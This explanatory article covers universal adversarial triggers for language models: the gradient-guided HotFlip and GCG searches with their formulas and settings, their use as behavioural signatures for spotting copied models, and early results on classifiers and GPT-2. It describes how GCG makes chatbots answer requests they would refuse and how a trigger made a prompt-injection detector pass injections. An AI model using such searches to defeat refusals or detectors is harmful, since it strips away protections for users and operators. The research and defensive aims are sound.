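# Universal adversarial triggers for large language models and their use as behavioural signatures of a model

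## What are universal adversarial triggers and behavioural signatures?

A universal adversarial trigger is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a language model towards a chosen output whatever text comes with it. Researchers find these sequences by automatic search, and the results often look like gibberish. The first ones date from 2019, when researchers used them to attack text-processing systems and to study what those systems had learned. Later work used similar strings to recognise copied models. If a strange string gets the same strange answer from one company's model and from a rival's service, but not from unrelated models, the match is evidence that the rival is running a copy. A pattern of responses that distinguishes a model and those derived from it from other models is a behavioural signature, which much of the literature calls a fingerprint.

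### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The same probabilities can also be used to classify texts. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin prompt the model for the sentiment and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

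The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings. Layers of arithmetic then turn the embeddings into probabilities for the next token. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the next word in the example was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. For each number in the calculation, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using a very large body of text.

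Trigger search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input instead. The searcher chooses an output, then uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embeddings to estimate which changes of wording would make that output more probable. The loss is also used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, which equals the exponential of the average loss per token. Random-looking strings have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

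### From adversarial examples to triggers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. Early methods computed a fresh alteration for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one alteration that would work on nearly all images. Formally, they wanted a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

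- it is small: ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, for a chosen limit ξ;
- for a natural image x drawn at random, the classifier's label for x + v differs from its label for x with probability at least 1 − δ.

They found such vectors for all six image classifiers they tried. The vectors changed no pixel value by more than 10, on images whose largest value averages about 250. For one network, CaffeNet, a single vector changed the label of 93.3% of 50,000 test images, none of which had been used to compute it. The lowest figure among the six was 77.8%. A vector computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, fooled another network on more than 30% of the test set. Vectors that work this well on unseen images must exploit something general in the classifier rather than a quirk of a few photographs.

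Words are discrete, so text can't be changed faintly in this way. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text by adding extra tokens to the start or end of an input. They define a universal adversarial trigger as an input-agnostic sequence of tokens that causes a specific prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. For a classifier of film reviews, their search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing it before a test review that calls a film "visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful" flips the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, although a human reader would find nothing negative in the three added words.

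A universal trigger is meant to work on any input, but in practice it works on only a proportion of inputs, and that proportion depends on which inputs are used. The trigger that cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% still failed on more than a quarter of them. An input-specific trigger, by contrast, is a string optimised for one question, and it may have no effect on another. Work on copied models uses both kinds. Wallace and colleagues point out that universal triggers are particularly useful for studying a model because their effect does not depend on the surrounding text, so they expose input-output patterns that the model has learned in general.

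### Two meanings of "universal"

A trigger may be called "universal" because it works on many inputs to one model or because it works on many models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both properties and called their image perturbations "doubly universal", but their results for the two differ considerably. The perturbation computed for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels on that network and between 39% and 46% on the other five. The one for VGG-19 transferred better, changing at least 53% of labels on every network. Its highest rate on another network was 73.5%, on VGG-16, which has nearly the same design.

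The gap can be wider with language models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested triggers on 13 open models and found that success on one model did not reliably carry over to others. The final "universal" in their title must mean "across models", so the title is consistent with a trigger working on many inputs to the model it was built for. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) uses the clearer terms "input-agnostic" and "model-agnostic". Wallace and colleagues make the distinction just as clearly, calling a trigger universal if it works across inputs and saying it transfers if it works on a model other than the one used to find it.

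An attacker wants as much of both properties as possible, whereas someone trying to recognise a copied model wants a trigger that transfers to every descendant of the original model but not to other models.

### Recognising a copied model

Suppose a company has trained a model and suspects that another firm's chatbot runs on a copy of it. The company's own model is the protected model, and the one behind the chatbot is the suspect model. The company has white-box access to the protected model, meaning that it holds the weights and can compute any probability or gradient. It has only black-box access to the suspect model, meaning that it can send prompts and read the answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assumes this setting. The owner cannot see the suspect model's weights, its token probabilities or how the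 service samples its answers. The owner also cannot read the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each user's message. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes real grounds for such suspicions, including a leaked commercial model and a relabelled open one, both from 2024.

Someone who copies a model may change its weights before deploying it. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on new data, compression stores them less precisely or deletes some of them, and merging combines them with the weights of another model. A model produced in any of these ways is a derived model. An independent model is built without using the protected weights. It may still have been trained on much of the same public text, share the same architecture and reach similar test scores, so general similarity is poor evidence of copying.

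A new model trained on the protected model's answers, without any access to its weights, is hard to place in this division. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the source's learned parameters, which such a model would seem not to do. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, a study of image classifiers, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) treated such a model as a stolen copy. A method's success rate can therefore depend on which definition its testers adopted.

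### Watermarks and signatures

An owner can make a model recognisable with a watermark, an identifying mark that someone puts into a model or its outputs on purpose. For instance, the owner can train the model to give a secret answer to a secret phrase and later try the phrase on a suspect model. The owner can choose an answer that no unrelated model would give by chance. But marking a model means altering it, which takes computation and may harm its performance. The more serious limitation, as Shao and colleagues stress, is that the owner must insert the watermark before release, so this method can't identify copies of an unmarked model that are already in circulation.

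The owner does not need to plan ahead in this way to use a signature. They examine the finished model for behaviour that is already peculiar to it, record that behaviour, and look for it in the suspect model. Adversarial strings can serve as signatures even though the owner constructs them, because the search for a string leaves the model unchanged and only finds a tendency it already had. Signatures provide weaker proof, however. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, note that evidence from similarity is generally probabilistic and lacks the guarantees that a cryptographic key can give.

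The literature uses "fingerprint", "watermark" and "trigger" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues class "instructional fingerprinting", which fine-tunes a model to answer planted phrases, as a watermark. Xu and colleagues instead use "fingerprint" as the general term, with "invasive" and "intrinsic" varieties. In work on watermarks, "trigger" usually means a phrase that someone planted during training, whereas an adversarial trigger is a string found by searching a model that nobody had prepared. Text watermarks are statistical marks in generated writing, usually used to show where a passage came from rather than whose weights produced it.

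### What a signature needs

A useful signature must persist in derived models and be absent from independent ones, and the owner must be able to read it through ordinary queries.

The first two pull against each other. A string that exploits something common to most language models may survive any amount of fine-tuning, but it will also work on models that nobody copied. A string that depends on fine detail in one set of weights will leave strangers alone and may stop working after the first round of further training. Lukas and colleagues put the compromise into a formula. For a given input and target answer, let T(copies) be the share of copied models that give the target and T(independents) the share of independent models that do. Their score, which they call conferrability, is

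T(copies) × (1 − T(independents)).

An input that works on 90% of copies and 10% of independent models scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. One that works on every model of both kinds scores 0, because it can't distinguish copies from independent models. To estimate the two shares, they trained 18 copies and 18 independent classifiers, and kept only inputs that scored at least 0.95. That is feasible for small image classifiers, but training dozens of large language models to test one signature would be too expensive for most owners. Wu and colleagues construct their prompts using only the protected model.

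Reading the signature is harder with language models than with classifiers, which return only a label. A chatbot may word the same answer differently each time, and the operator's system prompt can change its style or format. Wu and colleagues therefore ask multiple-choice questions. For each question, they optimise a separate string that changes the protected model's normal answer to another letter, which they record as the target. The suspect model's score is its hit rate, the share of test prompts on which it gives the recorded target. An answer that their program cannot interpret counts as a miss.

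### True positives, false positives and AUC

The owner must set a threshold to decide from a hit rate whether a model is derived from the protected one. In an invented example, a tester tries a signature on nine models of known origin. The four derived from the protected model have hit rates of 90%, 75%, 60% and 30%, and the five independent models have hit rates of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

If the tester calls anything above 50% a copy, the test flags three of the four derived models and none of the independent ones. The true positive rate, the share of real copies flagged, is 75%, and the false positive rate, the share of independent models wrongly flagged, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 25% flags the heavily altered fourth copy too, which raises the true positive rate to 100%. It also flags the independent model at 40%, which raises the false positive rate to 20%.

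AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores above a randomly chosen independent one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The derived model scores higher in all but one, where it scores 30% and the independent model scores 40%, so the AUC is 19/20 = 0.95. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

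Access to the suspect model's weights makes a large difference to this number. In Shao and colleagues' benchmark of 149 models, two methods that read the weights scored 0.994 and 0.995, while none of the four black-box methods reached 0.72. The newer black-box method of Wu and colleagues averaged 0.986 over four model families.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because an AUC depends on the models tested as well as on the method. TRAP, an earlier technique that uses optimised strings, scored 0.712 in the first study and 0.793 in the second. A method with a higher AUC is also not always a safer basis for an accusation of theft. Shao and colleagues found that TRAP had a higher ordinary AUC than MET, a rival black-box method (0.712 against 0.654), but a lower one (0.625 against 0.672) when they considered only thresholds with a false positive rate of 5% or less. The restricted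 comparison is more relevant to an owner who is about to accuse someone.

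## How is a trigger found?

To find a trigger, a researcher chooses the output it should cause, collects inputs on which it should work, and searches for the tokens that make that output most probable on average. Wallace and colleagues write this goal, the universal objective, as

arg min over t_adv of E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ], with t drawn from 𝒯.

- t is one input, such as a film review, and 𝒯 is the distribution that the inputs come from.
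- t_adv is the trigger, and (t_adv; t) is the trigger followed by the input.
- f is the model, so f(t_adv; t) is its prediction for the combined text.
- ỹ is the target output.
- L is the loss, which is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability.
- E is the expected value, here the average loss over inputs drawn from 𝒯.
- "arg min" means the trigger for which that average is smallest.

The objective is an average, so the best trigger may still fail on some inputs. If 𝒯 contains a single input, the same formula describes the search for an input-specific trigger.

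Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers and the number of possible film reviews to test them on is unlimited. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimate the average from batches of examples and improve the trigger a little at a time.

### The search loop

The researcher first fixes the trigger's length and fills it with a neutral word, so that a three-word trigger starts as "the the the". The program then repeats five steps:

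1. Attach the current trigger to every text in a batch.
2. Run the model on the batch, compute the loss for the target output, and compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding at each trigger position. Average each position's gradient over the batch.
3. At each position, estimate for every token in the vocabulary how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. Keep the k tokens with the largest estimated falls.
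4. Put these candidates into the trigger and run the model again to measure the real loss.
5. Keep the best result and go on to the next batch.

The estimate in step 3 is

(e′ − e) · g,

where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of the possible replacement, and g the averaged gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. This takes one short calculation per vocabulary token. For all the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, scoring the entire vocabulary cost less than running the model once.

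The method comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to a classifier that reads news stories character by character. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). *HotFlip* represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b subtracts 1 in a's place and adds 1 in b's, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradients) give this estimate for every possible replacement in the text. Measuring each change exactly would take a separate forward pass for each replacement.

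The formula with embeddings gives the same number, because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by a fixed table. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the largest positive change because they wanted to raise the loss on the correct label, whereas a trigger search selects the most negative change to lower the loss on a chosen target.

### One replacement by hand

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and the batch contains two reviews, A and B. The gradient at this position is (2, −1) for A and (−1, −1) for B, so the average is (0.5, −1). The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

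| Candidate | Step from (1, 0) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Average estimate | Real average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −4 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

For the first candidate, the average estimate is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −1.5. This is the largest estimated fall, so the program tries that token first. The other two tie at −1, but the average doesn't show that (1, 1) should help on both reviews while (−1, 0) should help on A and do harm on B.

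The last column shows what might happen when the program runs the model. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current embedding, which predicts the effect of small movements well. But a token swap is a jump to another point, and the loss may curve on the way there. To produce the column, suppose that the real change equals the estimate plus the square of the step's first entry. This extra term is flat at the starting point, so it doesn't affect the gradient. It adds 1 to the first candidate's change, nothing to the second's and 4 to the third's. As a result, one of the two tied candidates makes the trigger much worse, and the candidate with the best estimate is only second best. A program that relied on the estimates alone would therefore choose (0, 1), although checking all three candidates would show that (1, 1) is better.

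A trigger with several tokens introduces another source of error, because the program estimates the effect of each swap as if the rest of the trigger stayed the same, and then changes other positions as well.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the gradient's estimate is when searching for text that strongly activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. At various points in their searches, they sampled 64 swaps from the 1,024 with the best estimates and checked which ones helped. Swaps near the top of this ranking were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the biggest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew candidates from the model's own next-token predictions instead, they found many helpful swaps that the gradient had ranked badly. The worst-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation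 and formatting. Some of these features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, which makes them unusually hard targets, so the estimate may be less noisy when the goal is an ordinary output.

### Beam search

The simplest way to use the candidates is a greedy search, which chooses the best token for the first position, then the second, and so on. But the first token that works best on its own may not belong to the best combination. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several versions of the trigger at each step.

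With 20 candidates per position and a beam size of 5, the program tests 20 tokens in the first position and keeps the five triggers with the lowest real loss. It extends each of these with 20 candidates for the second position, tests all 100 resulting triggers, and again keeps the best five. Filling three positions takes 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 tests, whereas testing every combination of the same candidates would take 20³ = 8,000.

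Ebrahimi and colleagues had already used beam search to choose sets of character changes, though they ranked the sets by summing gradient estimates. With a beam size of 10, their news classifier chose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. Greedy search was less effective, especially at producing such confident errors.

### What changes from task to task

Only the loss depends on the task. For a classifier, Wallace and colleagues use the standard cross-entropy loss, −log p(ỹ), where p(ỹ) is the probability of the target label. They also ban words listed in a sentiment dictionary, since otherwise the search could return a word like "amazing", which obviously makes a review look positive.

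A reading-comprehension model answers a question by marking a span of words in a paragraph. It assigns each word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. The trigger goes in front of the paragraph and contains the false answer, for example "new york" for questions that begin with "where". The researchers fix those words in advance and optimise only the tokens around them. The loss is

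−log p(start of the target span) − log p(end of the target span).

Each type of question, such as "where" or "who", has its own trigger search, so a trigger has to work for any paragraph but only for questions of that type.

Text generation is harder to specify. A good language model continues whatever the user wrote, so one fixed continuation is unlikely to follow every input. Wallace and colleagues instead aim for a kind of content, using a set of example texts 𝒴. In their experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the examples were racist statements. For an example y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss they print is the average over examples and user inputs of

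Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t_adv, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

The bar means "given", so p is the probability of the example's next token given the trigger, the user's input and the example so far. As p rises towards 1, log(1 − p) falls without limit, so minimising the sum makes the examples more probable. Minimising the usual loss, −log p, also does this, but that loss falls fastest for unlikely tokens, whereas log(1 − p) falls fastest for tokens that are already likely.

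Wallace and colleagues found that a much simpler search worked about as well. They could use thirty handwritten statements, averaging about ten words each, instead of a large collection of real posts, and leave user inputs out of the search. The resulting trigger still worked in front of many inputs, although the simplified search had not selected for that.

### Search settings in 2019

Wallace and colleagues used modest settings because they had few graphics processors, and they expected larger values to do better.

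| Task | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, whole words | the the the | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, single characters | aaaa | 20 | 3 |
| Inference between two sentences | the | 40 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension | not stated | 20 | 5 |
| Text generation | a a a a a a | 100 | 1 |

Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. A single added word cut the sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Longer triggers are also easier to notice, so an attacker has a reason to keep them short.

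Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results for sentiment. A wider beam made little or no difference to classification but helped considerably in reading comprehension. This may be because the words around a false answer have to work in combination, while each word in front of a film review can shift the predicted sentiment more or less independently.

The starting point hardly mattered. Starting with repeated copies of the token closest to the average of all embeddings worked about as well as starting with repeated copies of "the". Several restarts ended at similar losses, so the researchers concluded that many different triggers are effective.

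Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, a method borrowed from work on images. It moves a token's embedding a small distance against the gradient, to e − αg for some step size α, and then replaces the result with the nearest real token. One difficulty is that the step can be too small to change the token. In the example above, a step with α = 0.4 moves the embedding (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), but the nearest token is still the original one. The method converged more slowly than the HotFlip estimate, and they used the estimate in all their experiments.

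### Greedy coordinate gradient

Most current work uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. Meade and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of the 2019 procedure. The same search works for harmless targets. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) ask a chatbot for a random string of digits and optimise a suffix that makes it choose a particular number. Their target is the complete opening of the reply, such as "Sure, here is a random string of 3 digits: 314".

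The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole target, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives a target's three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Gubri and colleagues found that this loss drops sharply in the first few steps and slowly after that.

GCG keeps the first-order estimate and the check against the real loss, but it has no beam. At each step, it does the following:

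1. It computes the gradient at every position of the trigger and lists the k most promising tokens for each.
2. It builds B candidate triggers, each of which differs from the current trigger in one place. It picks both the place and the new token at random, taking the token from that position's list.
3. It measures the real loss of all B candidates and adopts the one with the lowest.

Meade and colleagues use 20 tokens, k = 256 and B = 512, as Zou and colleagues did. The lists then contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of gibberish prompts, used 20 tokens with k and B both at 256 and ran for 1,000 steps, which means measuring the loss of 256,000 candidate strings.

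The method most similar to GCG is AutoPrompt, from 2020. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position in the trigger and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions. If no swap helps at the position AutoPrompt chooses, the step makes no progress. This difference, which Zou and colleagues call "seemingly minor", had a large effect. GCG made the open chatbot Vicuna produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. PEZ and GBDA, two methods that optimise in a continuous space, produced no exact matches.

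To make a trigger universal over inputs, Zou and colleagues sum the losses and gradients over several prompts. They start with one prompt and add the next only when the current trigger succeeds on all the earlier ones. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which optimises tokens placed after a fixed safety instruction, instead draws a new mini-batch of queries at every step, much as Wallace and colleagues did.

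GCG can also find triggers that fool a classifier, which was the original 2019 task. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used *TROPT*, their open-source toolkit for this kind of search, to optimise one trigger on 50 prompt injections, which are texts with hidden instructions for an AI system. The trigger made a detector label the vast majority of injections harmless when it was added to ones that the search had not used.

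### When to accept a swap and when to stop

In the original algorithm, GCG adopts the best of the B candidates even if it is worse than the current trigger. This can get the search out of a dead end, but the last trigger may not be the best one, so Meade and colleagues keep the trigger from the step with the lowest loss. The search can also loop back to triggers it has already tried. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that GCG is prone to such loops on strings of two to five tokens, and that the modifications in the Faster-GCG variant are especially important for strings of this length. *The Safety Operator* accepts a swap only if it lowers the measured loss. This prevents backward steps on the same batch, but makes the search more likely to get stuck.

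A search for a signature need not push the loss as low as possible. Wu and colleagues, who use GCG to find the strings for their multiple-choice questions, decide in advance how low the loss must go. As the target for each question, they choose the letter that the model considers least likely, and they drop the question if no letter is unlikely enough. They then stop as soon as

−log p(target letter) ≤ log(1 + e^(−Γ)),

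where Γ is the smallest log-odds they will accept. For Γ = 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, the search stops once the target letter reaches a probability of 95.3%, which is a loss of about 0.049. They stop there because the most strongly optimised strings also began to work on independent models. As a further check, they suggest putting each finished prompt to the protected model several times and keeping it only if the target comes back in at least a set share of the trials, somewhere between 80% and 95%.

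### Which tokens the search may use

An unrestricted search often finds a solution that is valid but useless. When Gubri and colleagues first ran GCG with a number as the target, the suffixes contained the answer as digits, English words, Roman numerals or pieces of French. The team now filters out digits and number words at every step. The 2019 ban on sentiment words had the same purpose.

Other restrictions come from how models read text. The search works on tokens, but a user sends text, which the service splits into tokens again, and the new split may differ from the one that the search optimised. Wallace and colleagues turned each new trigger back into text and split it again before continuing, and found that the problem rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens. A 20-token trigger has more places where the split can change. Implementations of GCG commonly discard candidates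 whose tokens change when converted to text and back, and many also exclude non-ASCII characters. Each filter leaves fewer swaps to choose from, so it may raise the lowest loss that the search can reach.

### Faster and more reliable searches

Researchers have proposed many improvements to GCG, usually testing each on different models and targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on the same four open models, giving each run the same amount of computation, about as much as one original GCG run. For each of 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, with 1 as the best rank.

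| Method | What distinguishes it | Approximate mean rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | GCG with slightly different sampling of candidates | 3 |
| MAC | GCG with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones | 3.5 |
| GCG | the 2023 original | 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | 5 |

HotFlip ranked last by a significant margin, and PEZ and GBDA also trailed. Differences in mean rank above 1.48 were statistically significant, including PAL's lead over GCG. Ranking the methods by the chatbots' actual responses gave a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.90). However, mean ranks do not measure how much further the better methods reduced the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif also optimised a separate string for each request, so their ranking applies most directly to input-specific triggers.

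RAL searches without using the gradient, yet it roughly matches GCG. Comparing RAL with PAL is more informative because they differ only in their use of the gradient. PAL is about two ranks better, so the gradient does help, but much of the progress must come from testing hundreds of swaps and keeping the best. Someone without access to a model's gradients can therefore still search effectively, provided they can measure the loss.

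*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient in GCG with a predicted one, which avoids the backward pass. The prediction can be inexact because the method still uses the true loss to choose each swap. The speedup is probably modest at the usual settings, since Zou and colleagues found that the forward passes for testing candidates take by far the most computation.

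Trigger searches can be unreliable as well as slow. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting string, the results typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation that ordinary text produced. Starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Meade and colleagues saw similar variation with chatbots. Of three triggers optimised jointly on two Llama 2 models, two had no effect on either model. Wallace and colleagues had found restarts unnecessary, but their classifiers were much smaller and easier to fool.

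Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT to address this problem. It uses beam search to find several promising starting strings, improves them in separate groups so that one early high scorer cannot displace the rest, and draws new tokens from both the gradient's lists and the model's own predictions. It produced a stronger activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. However, it kept ten candidate strings at a time, while GCG kept six, so the wider search may account for part of the gain. Nobody has yet shown that the same changes help find universal triggers, which have to work on many inputs.

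## What did the first triggers reveal about the models they fooled?

Wallace and colleagues ran their 2019 search against models for four tasks: judging film reviews, comparing two sentences, answering questions about a paragraph, and continuing a text.

### Film reviews

The first target was a small recurrent network, a kind of model that reads a sentence word by word. It was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and labelled 86.4% of the test sentences correctly. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Since there are only two labels, the classifier labelled the other 76.4% positive.

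A second classifier used ELMo, a model that builds each word's embedding from its characters and context. ELMo has no fixed table of word embeddings to search, so the researchers optimised the four characters of a single made-up word. Adding "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

Wallace and colleagues did not investigate why these strings work. A reader can guess why "comedy" might be linked to a good review, but it is hard to see what "zoning" has to do with a bad one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a follow-up that looks for natural-sounding triggers for the same task, argues that simple checks can catch such ungrammatical strings.

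### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the two are related. If the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" follows from it (entailment), and "There are two women in the living room" conflicts with it (contradiction). A hypothesis that may or may not be true given the premise is neutral. The models had learned the task from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 such pairs.

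The researchers added one word to the front of each hypothesis. They searched with the averaged gradients of two models, Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM. For the DA model, three of the words they found had these effects:

| Correct label | Added word | Model answers entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46% | 8.58% | 1.96% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.15% | 0.42% | 99.43% |
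| Entailment | championship | 0.06% | 98.40% | 1.54% |
| Contradiction | none | 5.10% | 10.10% | 84.80% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 0.03% | 29.04% | 70.93% |

The result for "nobody" is the most famous, but the model's answer is not plainly a mistake. "Nobody there are two women outdoors" isn't English, yet a person who had to choose a label might well call it a contradiction. "Championship" is better evidence because it isn't a negation, and it still made the model label almost every entailed hypothesis neutral.

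The triggers worked much less well on contradictions. The five most effective words lowered the DA model's accuracy on these examples by 18 points on average, and ESIM's by only 8.

### Questions about a paragraph

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues targeted BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model they chose for its simplicity. They optimised one trigger for each of four question types and counted a success only when the model returned exactly the false answer inside the trigger. They also tested the false answer without the optimised words around it, and the finished trigger with a different false answer.

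| Question | Number tested | False answer | Answer alone | Full trigger | New answer in the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | to kill american people | 0.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% (bomb in the classroom) |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% | 40.8% (jeff dean) |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 45.3% (april 2015) |
| Where | 478 | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% | 49.2% (los angeles) |

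Without a trigger, BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 32.3% of "why" questions, so under attack the false answer was about as common as the right one had been before. (The 72% in the paper's abstract comes from a shortened version of this trigger on a different model.)

The last column shows that the surrounding words promoted "los angeles" and "april 2015" as well as they promoted the original answers, even though the search had never optimised them for these replacements. Most of the effect therefore comes from the surrounding words, which will promote whatever answer someone puts among them.

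### Text generation

For GPT-2, the search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens, one of which names a racial group. The researchers generated 100 texts from the smallest version of the model, which has 117 million parameters, and labelled 63% of them by hand as explicitly racist. The figure was 2% when the prompt was only the group's name, so the name alone does not explain the result. The effect also persisted when the researchers substituted the name of another group.

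Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the labels behind the 63% figure are highly subjective. They also generated the 100 texts from the trigger alone, so the figure doesn't measure how often the trigger works when a user's words follow it, though they show examples in which it does.

### What "nobody" showed about the data

Wallace and colleagues argue that a trigger exposes "global model behavior" rather than a failure specific to one sentence, because it works on many different inputs. Their best evidence comes from SNLI, where other researchers had already found a pattern spanning many examples in the training data.

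In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced it to how people wrote the examples. Crowd workers saw a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to deny that anyone is there, or to say that the people in the picture are asleep. "Cat" was common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have contributed too, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

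Patterns like these, which come from how people made a dataset rather than from the task, are called annotation artefacts. They let a simple word-counting classifier label 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly without seeing the premises. Always guessing the most common label would get 34.3% right. In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69% with a neural network.

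Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between a word and a label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The ratio equals the label's share among examples with the word, divided by its share among all examples. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label.

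Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted the word "nobody" 592 times in a sample of about 134,000 SNLI training pairs, and 93% of those uses were in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of all examples, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between "nobody" and the contradiction label is ln(0.93 / 0.333), or about 1.03.

Rare words distort a ranking by PMI. A word that occurs only five times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of ln(1 / 0.333), or 1.10, and would outrank "Nobody". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels. The share for "Nobody" becomes (551 + 100) / (592 + 300), or 73%, and its PMI falls to 0.78. The rare word's share becomes 105 / 305, or 34%, and its PMI falls to 0.03.

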